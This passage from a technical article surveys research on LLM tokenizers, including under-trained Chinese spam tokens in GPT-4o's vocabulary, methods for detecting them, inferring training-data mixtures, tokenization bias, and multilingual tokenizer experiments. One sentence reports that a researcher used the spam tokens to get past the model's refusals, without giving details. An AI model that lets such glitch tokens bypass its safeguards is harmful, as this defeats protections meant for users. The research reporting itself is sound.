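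Chinese also has no spaces between words to stop merges, so the phrase "watch free videos" can become a single token in Chinese but not in English. BPE keeps the shorter tokens it merges into longer ones, so the five-character Chinese name of one Japanese porn actress takes up four entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary, one for the full name and three for fragments of it.

If the developer later removes the spam from the model's training text but keeps the vocabulary, the spam entries become under-trained tokens. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that developers usually train the tokenizer early and may go on filtering the model's data for months. Without the spam entries, the tokenizer would split the same phrase into common characters that appear often in the training text. As a single token, the phrase is one unfamiliar unit that gives the model no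 direct information about its characters. Ordinary words can have the same problem, as with the Tamil entries in the later experiment with 54 tokenizers.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such tokens from a model's internal numbers. Training adjusts the embedding of an input token only when that token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step. If a token never occurs, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and its embedding moves towards zero. An unusually small embedding therefore suggests that the token may have been missing from the training text.

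A model also has an output embedding for each token, which it uses to calculate the probability of writing that token next. At every step, training makes the wrong tokens less probable. Tokens that are never right all move in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of entries known to be unused and measure how far each token *e* is from this average *u*:

distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|).

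The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers rely on this second measure for models whose input and output embeddings are the same numbers.

They then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and give the model prompts that would lead it to repeat a normal token. If the probability of the right token stays below 1%, they count it as under-trained. They checked the method on a version of OLMo where they knew how many times each token occurred in training, and both measures followed those counts closely. Testing only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175 tokens as under-trained, compared with 191 when they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens.

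In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. The share depends heavily on the model's training text. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B use nearly the same vocabulary, which was built from the Pile, a public text collection. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile and has only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo was trained on a different collection, Dolma, and has more than 170. The models differ in other ways, but this gap is what one would expect if tokens end up under-trained because the text used to build the vocabulary doesn't match the text used to train the model.

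OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so Land and Bartolo could not measure its embeddings. Instead, they asked OpenAI's models to reformat a list of "passwords" without changing them, and looked for strings that a model failed to copy. Several of the under-trained tokens they report for GPT-4o appear to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app.

### Asking models to explain and repeat the phrases

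Zhang and colleagues tested many more of the phrases by asking ten OpenAI models to explain or repeat ordinary Chinese tokens and spam tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Explain: ordinary | Explain: spam | Repeat: ordinary | Repeat: spam |
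|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-4-turbo uses GPT-4's tokenizer, which has no entries for the spam phrases and splits them into smaller pieces. GPT-4-turbo repeated all of the phrases correctly, while the newer models failed on 40% to 67% of them. Ignorance of Chinese gambling can't explain the failures, because a model can repeat a phrase without knowing what it means. A general weakness in Chinese can't explain them either, because the newer models repeated ordinary Chinese tokens well.

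Some of the phrases are hard to explain however a tokenizer splits them, and GPT-4-turbo did 14 points worse on spam than on ordinary tokens. GPT-4o did 44 points worse. The 30-point difference is an estimate of how much having the phrases as single tokens hurt GPT-4o's performance, though a rough one because the two models also differ in their training. Still, it would be odd for the older model to do so much better for any other reason.

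This is stronger evidence of harm from the tokenizer than the Arabic place names or the British spellings are, but the harm also depends on the training text. A model could handle the phrases as single tokens if it had seen them often enough, and could still copy them character by character if it had rarely seen them.

Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4o "translated" some of the long tokens into words that were not in the prompt. Geng also reported using the tokens to get past the model's refusals, but did not publish those tests.

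### Inferring the mixture from the order of merges

A tokenizer's vocabulary reveals something about the text it was built from, even if the developer keeps that text secret. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the text was in each language from the order in which BPE made its merges. Each merge joins the pair that was most frequent at that moment, so the order limits how much of the text can have been in each language.

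Suppose a tokenizer's training text contains only English and Spanish, and three letter pairs occur at these invented rates per thousand pairs.

| Pair | In English | In Spanish | Mixture with 40% English | Mixture with 60% English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d + e | 5 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| t + h | 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| u + e | 0 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The tokenizer merged d + e first, then t + h, then u + e. Let *a* be the English share. Because d + e came before t + h,

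5*a* + 25(1 − *a*) ≥ 30*a*, so *a* ≤ 1/2.

Because t + h came before u + e,

30*a* ≥ 15(1 − *a*), so *a* ≥ 1/3.

Two comparisons already place the English share between 33% and 50%. With 60% English, t + h would have come first.

A real tokenizer has many thousands of merges, and each one implies that the merged pair was more common in the training text than every other pair available at that step. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in sample text for each language, recounting after each merge. Because their samples are not the developer's actual text, some of the resulting inequalities will contradict each other, so they choose the language shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

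They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of ten languages. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language when the samples came from the same source as the tokenizer's training text, and about 1.7 points when the tokenizer was trained on web pages and the samples came from Wikipedia.

They estimate that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2% for the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put Chinese at 0.8%, below Hindi at 1.4% and French at 2.9%. An estimate this small is uncertain, especially if OpenAI's Chinese text contained much more spam than the sample did. For the older tokenizer, the Chinese estimate rounds to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's vocabulary is free of spam because its training text was clean, but there may have been too little Chinese for long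 phrases of any kind to become tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the amount of spam. BPE adds tokens roughly in order of frequency, so a token's position in the vocabulary indicates how common its string was. On mC4, where they could check the result, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated from the position of the porn actress's name that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. They then added such pages to the Pile so that they made up 0.5% of it, and trained a new tokenizer. The name was at position 181,497 in the new vocabulary, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's.

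This match is weaker support than it looks, because the experiment made the pages 0.5% of the whole Pile, which is mostly English, not 0.5% of its Chinese text. If only 0.8% of OpenAI's text was Chinese, pages that made up 0.5% of the whole would be more than half of the Chinese text, which is hard to believe.

The paper's claim that the name is about 2.6 times as frequent as a polite Chinese word for "hello" is also doubtful. The greeting's position in the vocabulary, 188,633, is close to the name's, so the two strings should be about equally common. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from weighting each token by its length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

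### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary in later models. Zhang and colleagues list o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 among those that share it. The model card for *gpt-oss*, a pair of OpenAI models with public weights, describes their tokenizer as GPT-4o's with extra tokens for formatting chats. The spam entries remain in this larger vocabulary, which has 201,088 tokens in total.

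OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), the company trained it from scratch, so it could have replaced the vocabulary. But retraining alone doesn't show that the spam entries are gone, because GPT-4.5 was also fully retrained and kept the old vocabulary.

### Whether the models learned from the spam

The vocabulary is evidence only about the tokenizer's training text. OpenAI has not published that text or the text it used to train the models. The company may have removed the spam before pretraining, or left some of it in.

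Zhang and colleagues think that the spam stayed in the pretraining text and was missing from later training. When they gave the models one spam phrase, the answer often contained others, which suggests that the phrases appeared together in the training data. Developers have reported similar output without any such prompt. *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes GPT-5.2 writing advertisements for Chinese gambling sites where it should have called a software tool. Another post, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, reports lottery phrases from GPT-5.4. Training makes a token very improbable if it is never the correct next token, so these outputs, if the reports are accurate, are easier to explain if the training data contained some of the spam.

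The public weights of gpt-oss provide more direct evidence. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) found about 936 tokens with embeddings near zero. These were reserved entries, unused bytes and one odd byte sequence. None were Chinese spam tokens, some of which had unusually large embeddings. A reader objected that many things affect an embedding's size, including how the developer applies weight decay.

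Finke also asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate 50 Chinese tokens with large embeddings and to name their language. All the models recognized one phrase about watching porn videos, but they failed on many other tokens. They did better on tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rank correlation was 0.448. Some of those results are spam, and others are lists of phrases for moderators to block. A model could therefore have learned a pornographic phrase from a list of banned words, even if its developer had removed every pornographic page.

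## The effect of a single vocabulary entry

The Chinese spam phrases were harder for GPT-4o to copy because each was a single token, but those tokens had probably appeared very rarely in its training data. Most vocabulary entries are strings that appear often in training, and having their own token could be an advantage for these strings. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more probability a model assigns to a string when the string has its own token than when the tokenizer splits it.

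Comparing whole words with split ones does not isolate the effect of a single vocabulary entry, because BPE gives tokens to the most frequent strings, which models predict better anyway. Scoring the same word both whole and split in a finished model doesn't work either, since its training text contained only one of the two versions. Comparisons of whole tokenizers, such as the one in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, change thousands of entries at once.

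### Strings on either side of the cutoff

BPE's merges add entries to the vocabulary roughly in order of frequency, and the developer stops at a round number such as 32,000. The string at position 31,990 gets a token and the one at 32,010 doesn't, although they are about equally common and the developer chose 32,000 without considering either.

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for estimating effects from cutoffs like this one. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every student who scores at least 80 on an exam. Winners would probably get better grades than other students even without the money, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the scholarship's effect. But students who scored 79 and 81 are nearly alike. If later grades rise smoothly with exam scores except for a jump at 80, the jump is an estimate of the scholarship's effect on grades.

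In a tokenizer, the rank corresponds to the exam score and the token to the scholarship. Let *Y*₁(*s*) be the average log-probability that a model gives the characters of string *s*, in the places where *s* occurs, if *s* has its own token. Let *Y*₀(*s*) be the same average if it doesn't. No single model can provide both numbers for one string, so Lesci and colleagues estimate the average difference at the cutoff *K*:

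ψ = E[ *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(*s*) | rank of *s* = *K* ].

This requires one main assumption, that without the token the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank. They then fit the regression

*Y*(*s*) = α + β × rank(*s*)/1000 + ψ *W*(*s*) + error,

where *W*(*s*) is 1 if the string has a token and 0 if it doesn't. The term with β accounts for the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump.

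Suppose a tokenizer has a cutoff of 32,000 and a model gives these invented results for two dishes:

| | goulash | biryani |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 31,000 | 33,000 |
| Tokens | goulash | bir + yani |
| Average log-probability | −7.9 | −9.3 |

The difference in log-probability is 1.4. If log-probability falls by 0.1 for every thousand places in the ranking, the 2,000 places between the dishes account for 0.2. The remaining 1.2 is the estimate of ψ. Since e^1.2 is about 3.3, the token makes goulash about 3.3 times as probable as it would otherwise be.

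A single pair of dishes is weak evidence because the dishes also differ in other ways. Lesci and colleagues therefore used a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. Their estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side. They left out strings that are part of a longer token, such as "he" when "hello" is also in the vocabulary, because the longer token changes how often the tokenizer uses the shorter one.

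Developers rarely publish which strings would have come next in the ranking, so the researchers trained their own models. They built a tokenizer with 320,000 entries and cut it off at about 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000. The main models had 57, 340 and 850 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The researchers trained both the tokenizers and these models on MiniPile, a collection of a million documents. Strings on both sides of a cutoff therefore share the same model and training text, so ψ is close to a pure tokenizer effect.

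### How much a token adds

The best-known result is that having its own token can make a string up to 17 times as probable. This figure comes from a very small model, with 57 million parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 32,000, at the end of training. *TokEval* repeats the figure without mentioning the model's size. Strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings without one. The difference is 2.88 nats (units of natural logarithm), and e^2.88 is nearly 18, slightly more than the reported 17. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 40,000.

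In small models, the effect reached 2.51 nats with WordPiece, or a factor of 12. In the 850-million-parameter model, it was only about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The effect was about the same at 340 million parameters, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and a factor of 17 is a poor estimate for the models people use today.

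These factors also compare averages of logarithms, which give great weight to very low probabilities. Suppose a whole name has a probability of 0.005 in each of two sentences, while a split name has 0.01 in one and 0.0001 in the other. The average probabilities are almost equal, but the average log-probabilities differ by 1.6 nats, a factor of five. This matters because Lesci and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of strings without their own token varied far more from one context to another.

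Before training, a model gives every token about the same probability, so a one-token string has a probability of about 1/32,000 and a two-token string has that number squared, a gap of about 10.4 nats in log-probability. In the smallest model, the gap had dropped sharply by step 2,000 of 50,000, then slowly grew. Lesci and colleagues found this growth counterintuitive because they prove that the effect is zero for a perfect model, and a better model should be closer to a perfect one. The effect did not shrink during training in the largest models either.

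The effect was weaker with the vocabulary of 8,000 and about equally strong with 32,000 and 128,000. Strings near the 8,000 cutoff are more common, and the researchers suggest that a model may learn to predict a split string better when the string appears more often in training.

### Different splits of the same characters

The usual calculation of a string's probability counts only the standard split. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), models typically give the other splits very little probability, so leaving them out is unlikely to explain a gap of 1 to 3 nats.

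A more likely reason is that errors multiply. If a model's estimates for "bir" and for "yani" after it are both 20% too low, its probability for "biryani" is 36% too low. Estimates can also be too high, but a 20% underestimate lowers an average of logarithms more than a 20% overestimate raises it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem that even perfect training would not remove. For example, a language might have two letters, A and B, with B following A 40% of the time. The vocabulary has three tokens, AA, A and B, and the tokenizer always takes the longest match. It uses the single token A only when the next letter is B, because otherwise it would have used AA. If a prompt ends in the token A, a perfectly trained model therefore gives B a probability of 100% instead of 40%, and more training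 data brings an imperfect model closer to 100%.

Phan and colleagues recover the right answer from the same model by going back to an earlier point in the text. Suppose the letter before the A was B, and A follows B half the time. After B, the model gives the token A a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the token AA a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Both tokens begin with the letter A, but that letter is followed by B only when the token is A, so the probability of B after A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%. In a test on artificial text of this kind, the method recovered the true probabilities without retraining.

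Both papers use the term "tokenization bias", but Lesci and colleagues argue that the problem Phan and colleagues describe is a misuse of the tokenizer, because the prompt stops in the middle of what should be a token. This problem can also work against names that have their own token. If a vocabulary includes both "Nan" and "Nancy", and a user types "Nan" and asks for the rest of the name, the model is unlikely to suggest "Nancy". In the training text, "cy" almost never followed the token "Nan", because the tokenizer wrote "Nancy" as one token. The model would not have this problem completing "Nic" to "Nichelle" if the tokenizer always split that name into "Nic" and "helle".

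Unfamiliar splits also affect how well models understand a text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave three models the same test questions in 27 languages, split in the standard way or at random. Random splits lowered the average score by 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell less in English than in most languages, and fell more in languages that the tokenizer already broke into more pieces. A model trained without a particular vocabulary entry would have learned from the split version, so these losses don't show the effect of a missing entry. Further training on varied splits reduced the losses, and training on English alone also helped in other languages.

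### What carries over to names and dishes

If having its own token makes any string more probable, cultures whose names more often have tokens get an advantage. Wolfe and Caliskan's figures for BERT allow a rough estimate of its size. Among the names they studied, 61.9% of white men's names were single tokens, compared with 8.1% of Black women's. If each such token added 1 nat to a name's log-probability, white men's names would gain 0.54 nats more on average, a factor of 1.7 in probability. With the smallest model's 2.88 nats, the factor would be 4.7. But the median white man's name appeared 18 times as often in Wikipedia as the median Black woman's, so frequency could matter much more than tokens.

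Even the lower factor may be too high, because many of these names are far more common than strings near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think their estimate holds outside the window, because log-probability hardly changed with rank inside it. But a window of 5,000 positions around 32,000 is weak evidence about a name near position 2,000, and the weaker effect with the smallest vocabulary suggests that common strings gain less. The estimate also mostly compares strings kept as one token with strings split into two, so it doesn't show what happens to a surname split into four or five. All the models were trained on English.

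A word can also become more probable without the model understanding it any better. In the earlier example of bias scores, "majboos" had a total probability of 0.0072 and "pizza" 0.010. An effect of 1 nat would raise "majboos" to about 0.02 and put it ahead, even if the model knew nothing more about the dish. In Arabic, models did worst at recognizing place names that are single tokens. Splitting a word does create extra work for the model, which has to rebuild the word's meaning from its pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) calls this detokenization. Probabilities alone can't show whether that work leaves the model with a poorer grasp of rare names.

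No one appears to have applied regression discontinuity to names or dishes yet. In the closest study, Nayeem and Rafiei matched whole and split first names on voter counts, but they say their design doesn't isolate the effect of the token. A cutoff would handle frequency better. It would work even if the model and the tokenizer were trained on different text, as long as the names' frequency in the model's text didn't also jump at the cutoff, and there is little reason it should.

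The main obstacle is a shortage of names. Nayeem and Rafiei found 4,998 first names that are single tokens in DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000, or 4% of the entries. If names are equally common near the cutoff, a window of 5,000 strings would contain about 200 of them, or 25 for each of eight groups. Estimates from so few names would be very unstable. Researchers could combine results from several vocabulary sizes, but each size would require training another model.

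Since they have to train a model anyway, they could instead choose at random which names get a token. They would list names and dishes from several cultures, including very common ones, pick a random half of those that have a token, and replace the final merges of that half with other entries, as in the experiment proposed for Arabic names. Random choice would make the two halves alike on average in frequency, length and ambiguity, at every level of frequency. With *C*(*s*) equal to 1 for one culture and 0 for another, the regression would be

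*Y*(*s*) = α + ψ *W*(*s*) + δ *C*(*s*) + λ *W*(*s*) *C*(*s*) + error.

Here ψ is the effect of a token for the culture coded 0, δ is the gap between the cultures when neither has tokens, and λ is the extra effect of a token for the culture coded 1. The same model could also answer questions about each dish's origin. If tokens raised the dishes' probabilities but not the share of correct answers, they would make the model mention the dishes more often without improving its knowledge of them.

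A less artificial version would add text on a subject such as Gulf cooking to the tokenizer's training data but leave the model's training data unchanged. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) argues that merge order depends mostly on the corpus as a whole, and that a single added dataset matters mainly by making some rare strings common enough to enter the vocabulary. If so, a modest amount of text could add tokens for the names of a few dozen dishes while changing little else in the vocabulary. But the argument relies on a simplified model of BPE, so researchers would have to check which other entries had changed.

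## Fifty-four tokenizers tested on one training corpus

Clara Meister, Gül Sena Altıntaş and Antoine Bosselut ran the largest experiment so far comparing models trained on the same corpus with different tokenizers. Their paper, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, was released in October 2026. They trained 123 models, and their main comparison uses 54 tokenizers.

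Each model in that comparison has 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.2 billion tokens, with the same architecture, text collection and training settings. English makes up 37% of the 25-gigabyte collection, 30 other languages make up 33%, and the rest is mathematics and code. English has 9.2 gigabytes of text, Russian has 4.5 and Tamil has only 17 megabytes, which is about six million characters because each Tamil letter takes three bytes. Every model went through the collection two to three times, a common practice when a language has little text.

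The researchers built 52 of the tokenizers and took the other two from the Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo models. All 54 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. They differ in their algorithm, in the rule that divides text before merging, in how they encode characters, and in the text used to train them.

### How bits per byte works

Since the average loss per token depends on how finely a tokenizer cuts the text, Meister and colleagues use bits per byte (BPB). For a text of *B* bytes that a tokenizer cuts into tokens *t*₁ to *t*_N,

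BPB = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ log₂ *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

The sum is the model's total loss on the text in bits, and *B* is the same for every tokenizer. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 20-byte sentence into four tokens, with a loss of 5 bits each, and another cuts it into eight tokens, with a loss of 3 bits each. The second model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 24 bits rather than 20. Its BPB is therefore 1.2 rather than 1.0, so it predicts the sentence less well. On a 100-byte sentence, a rise of 0.1 BPB adds 10 bits, which means the model gives the sentence a probability about 1,000 times lower.

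The researchers measured BPB on FLORES+, an updated version of the FLORES-200 translations, which were not in the training text. They retrained some models with the same tokenizer but different random starting values. A language's BPB typically changed by 0.0023 between such runs, so differences between tokenizers that are much larger than this are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Every language changes, but not in the same way

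In all 31 languages, BPB varied more across the 54 tokenizers than between retrained copies of one model. It varied most in Chinese, with a standard deviation of 0.062, followed by Bengali and Korean. Sixteen of the tokenizers were best for at least one language. A tokenizer that beats another in one language also beats it in a second, randomly chosen language about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

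BPB varied more for languages with less model-training data. The rank correlation between a language's share of the data and the spread of its BPB was −0.52, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Chinese is the main exception, with a wide spread despite having the sixth-largest share of the data.

The amount of data may not cause this pattern. Most of the languages with the smallest shares also use non-Latin scripts, and script alone explains 17% of the variation in spread, compared with 8% for the amount of data. Random restarts also changed BPB more in languages with little data, so noise may account for part of the correlation.

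Language accounts for 99.4% of the variance in BPB across all combinations of tokenizer and language. Languages differ in script, grammar and how predictable their text is, as well as in training data, so this figure is not evidence that training data matters far more than tokenization. BPB also depends on how many bytes a language needs. The average test sentence takes 124 bytes in Chinese and 356 in Bengali. If a model needed 150 bits for both versions, its BPB would be 1.21 in Chinese and 0.42 in Bengali, even though it predicted the same content equally well.

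The main comparison doesn't measure the effect of training data, because it didn't vary the amount of text in a language while keeping the tokenizer fixed. The remaining 0.6% is also a misleading measure of the tokenizer's importance. Variance is based on squared differences, so 0.6% of the variance corresponds to about 8% of the total standard deviation. The figure also depends on which tokenizers the researchers chose. Theirs all have vocabularies of similar size, and including byte-level tokenizers would probably have produced larger differences.

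### Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training data

For the next test, Meister and colleagues compared four tokenizers, trained on English alone, the six languages with the most data, 21 languages and all 31. The models' training text always included all 31. For each language, the researchers compared the average BPB with tokenizers that left it out to the average with those that included it. For English, they used a separate tokenizer trained without English web text. Leaving a language out raised its BPB in all 31 cases, most in Chinese (by 0.264) and Korean (by 0.088).

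Training the tokenizer on all 31 languages instead of six lowered BPB in 30 of them and changed English BPB by less than the difference between random restarts. Training it on English alone raised the 31-language average by 0.039, the largest effect of any single change tested. Changes to the rule that divides text before merging moved the average by less than 0.01. Parity-aware BPE, which favours languages with long token sequences, raised the average by 0.020 in the one direct comparison with ordinary BPE.

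These results seem to contradict *TokEval*, in which cutting the tokenizer's training data from 30 languages to six slightly improved the average over a large multilingual test set. The difference probably lies in which languages the models had learned. A large test set consists mostly of languages that the model never trained on, and more vocabulary entries can worsen results for those languages. When Meister and colleagues trained four tokenizers on a sample of a much larger pool of languages, average BPB rose by 0.20 to 0.42 in 183 languages that were missing from the models' training data. The vocabulary had entries for many of these languages, but the models had hardly any text from which to learn them, much as with GPT-4o's Chinese spam phrases.

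### Giving rarer languages more tokenizer-training data

Giving a language a larger share of the tokenizer's training data doesn't necessarily help, even if leaving it out does harm. The researchers tried two ways of increasing the share, and both made prediction worse in the languages that were supposed to benefit.

In five pairs of tokenizers, they compared shares proportional to the available text with equal shares for all 30 languages other than English. Equal shares raised the average BPB of the 15 languages with the least text by between 0.003 and 0.018. They then reversed the usual order in another tokenizer, giving Tamil the largest share. This tokenizer used 62% fewer tokens per Tamil word, a great improvement by the usual measures of fairness, but the model predicted Tamil much less well. The table gives the change in BPB compared with the ordinary tokenizer, first for models trained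 on the same text several times and then for models trained on each document only once.

| Language | Text repeated | No text repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | within 0.01 of zero |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

For Bengali, the increase with repeated text is about 93 bits for an average sentence. The main set of tokenizers gave a similar result for Tamil. In most languages, tokenizers that used fewer tokens had lower BPB, but in Tamil they tended to have higher BPB.

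With repeated text, languages with less data had larger increases (rank correlation −0.59). The researchers twice assigned the same shares to languages at random and found no significant pattern either time. They also found none without repetition, so the general finding that rarer languages are affected worst may hold only for models trained on the same text more than once. About half of Tamil's increase remained without repetition.

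Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text to learn the new entries. A tokenizer with few Tamil entries splits Tamil into short fragments that recur very often, even in 17 megabytes of text. When the tokenizer has many Tamil entries, it uses longer pieces, and the model has far fewer examples from which to learn each piece's embedding.

The researchers' own check supports only part of this explanation. Rare entries were harder to predict. Long Tamil tokens that occurred no more than 100 times in training took 1.13 bits per byte, compared with 0.54 for tokens of the same length that occurred more than 1,000 times. But rare entries account for at most 13.6% of Tamil's increase. Tokens that exist in both vocabularies and occurred about equally often in training also became harder to predict, taking 1.61 times as many bits with the new tokenizer.

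Another possible explanation is that longer tokens occur in fewer different contexts. A model that reads those contexts repeatedly may memorize them instead of learning how the token is used elsewhere. This would explain why repetition roughly doubles the harm to Tamil, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

Proposals to make tokenizers fairer by equalizing token counts would make a model cheaper to use in Tamil, but they could also make it worse at Tamil unless the developer finds more Tamil text. The experiment tested one model size and one training method, so it doesn't show that lowering the token premium is always harmful. A company with several gigabytes of Tamil text might well find that a lower premium makes its model better at Tamil.

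### Fourteen off-the-shelf tokenizers

Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of training their own. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 popular tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries (ByT5) to more than 250,000. For each tokenizer, they trained a model with about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, of which 40% were English and 15% each were Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Tokens that appeared in more than one vocabulary started with the same embedding in each model, which removed one source of random variation.

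The team wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions about facts such as the capital of France or the number of legs a cow has, and native speakers translated them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 88 (TokenMonster) | 100 (Llama-3.2, BLOOM) |
| Italian | 92 | 82 (Tekken) | 97 (four tokenizers) |
| Turkish | 81 | 68 (TokenMonster) | 88 (Tekken) |
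| Farsi | 78 | 70 (TokenMonster) | 85 (Qwen-3, Tekken) |
| Chinese | 76 | 68 (BLOOM) | 88 (XGLM, mBERT) |

The paper's table appears to mislabel Italian, Turkish and Chinese. The labels used above match the paper's text and a second table. With the printed labels, the model with the Aya tokenizer would have scored above 100% on some altered Chinese questions.

Token counts don't explain these scores. BLOOM's tokenizer uses the fewest tokens per Chinese word, 1.16, but the model trained with it had the lowest Chinese score. XGLM's uses 2.19, and its model tied for the highest. In Farsi, the model with GPT-2's English-only tokenizer got 78% right with 4.91 tokens per word, while the one with GPT-4o's tokenizer got 75% with 1.93. That difference is one question out of 40, so the ranking of individual tokenizers is uncertain. The questions are unusually easy, because the team kept only those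 that more than 70% of the models answered correctly.

Altıntaş and colleagues were more interested in what happens when people write the same question differently. Native speakers produced nearly 5,000 questions in all, including versions with typing errors, dialect words, and Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s". The researchers measured the relative drop in accuracy,

drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions.

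Typing errors and similar noise caused an average drop of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Across all types of change, the model with TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 entries trained only on English, had the smallest average drop, at 17%. It also had the lowest score on the original questions, so its score had less room to fall. The other 13 models dropped by between 22% and 27%. When the team trained the model with the Llama tokenizer from three different random starts, its drops ranged from 24% to 27%, so most of the differences among those 13 tokenizers may be due to chance.

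With every tokenizer, accuracy fell when Farsi questions used dialect words. The drop ranged from 22% to 37% and averaged 30%, compared with 15% for Turkish dialects and 12% for Italian ones. Choosing a different one of these 14 tokenizers would therefore not have solved the problem. A shortage of dialect text in the training data is a likely cause, but the team did not vary the data to test this.

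### Equal tokens or equal text

Both teams gave every model the same number of training tokens, as developers usually do, so a model whose tokenizer cuts text into more pieces trained on less text. In *TokSuite*, the ByT5 model trained on 100 gigabytes and the XGLM model on 477, so the two differ in training data as well as tokenizer.

The same problem affects the test that left languages out. The model was typically trained on 18% less text in a language that the tokenizer had left out, because the tokenizer split that language into more tokens. Languages that lost more text also tended to have larger increases in BPB. Part of the harm therefore came from the reduction in training text, which the change of tokenizer caused.

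One way to avoid this is to train the models on the same number of bytes. When Meister and colleagues gave the rarer languages more tokenizer-training data, they adjusted the number of training steps so that each model trained on about as much text in total as the reference model. The model with the new tokenizer trained on slightly more Tamil, so too little Tamil text can't explain why it predicted Tamil worse.

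But the model with the new tokenizer received that Tamil text as fewer tokens, so it made fewer predictions in Tamil during training. The researchers therefore also matched the token counts, changing the training text until this model received as many tokens of each language as the reference model had. For Tamil, this probably took about 2.6 times as much text. They then trained a model with each combination of tokenizer and text. The table gives Tamil's BPB relative to the reference model.

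| Tokenizer | Original text | Text with more Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −0.052 |
| Extra Tamil entries | +0.267 | +0.181 |

This two-by-two experiment separates the effects of the tokenizer and the training text. Changing the tokenizer raised BPB by 0.267 with the original text and by 0.233 with more Tamil. Increasing the Tamil text lowered BPB by 0.052 with the ordinary tokenizer and by 0.086 with the new one, which had more Tamil entries to learn. These results don't show that tokenizers generally matter more than data, because this tokenizer was an extreme design and a larger increase in Tamil text might have had a much larger effect.

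Matching on bytes also reversed one of the researchers' 25 comparisons between pairs of tokenizers. Across the main set, tokenizers that packed more bytes into each token had lower BPB, but most of that advantage disappeared after a correction for how much text each model was trained on. The link between BPB and tokens per word remained mostly intact after the correction. Efficient tokenizers may therefore look better partly because their models were trained on more text in the same number of tokens.

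Byte matching also has a disadvantage, because the models train for different numbers of steps. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on the same text, the one with the Comma tokenizer needed about 162,000 steps and the one with Gemma-2's about 96,000. The average drops on altered questions stayed between 23% and 25%, but scores on the original questions were less stable. The Qwen-3 model's score fell from 88% to 81%, even though it was trained on more text and more tokens than before. This suggests that the scores are noisy, which is another reason not to rely on small differences between the 14 tokenizers.

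### An objection to bits per byte

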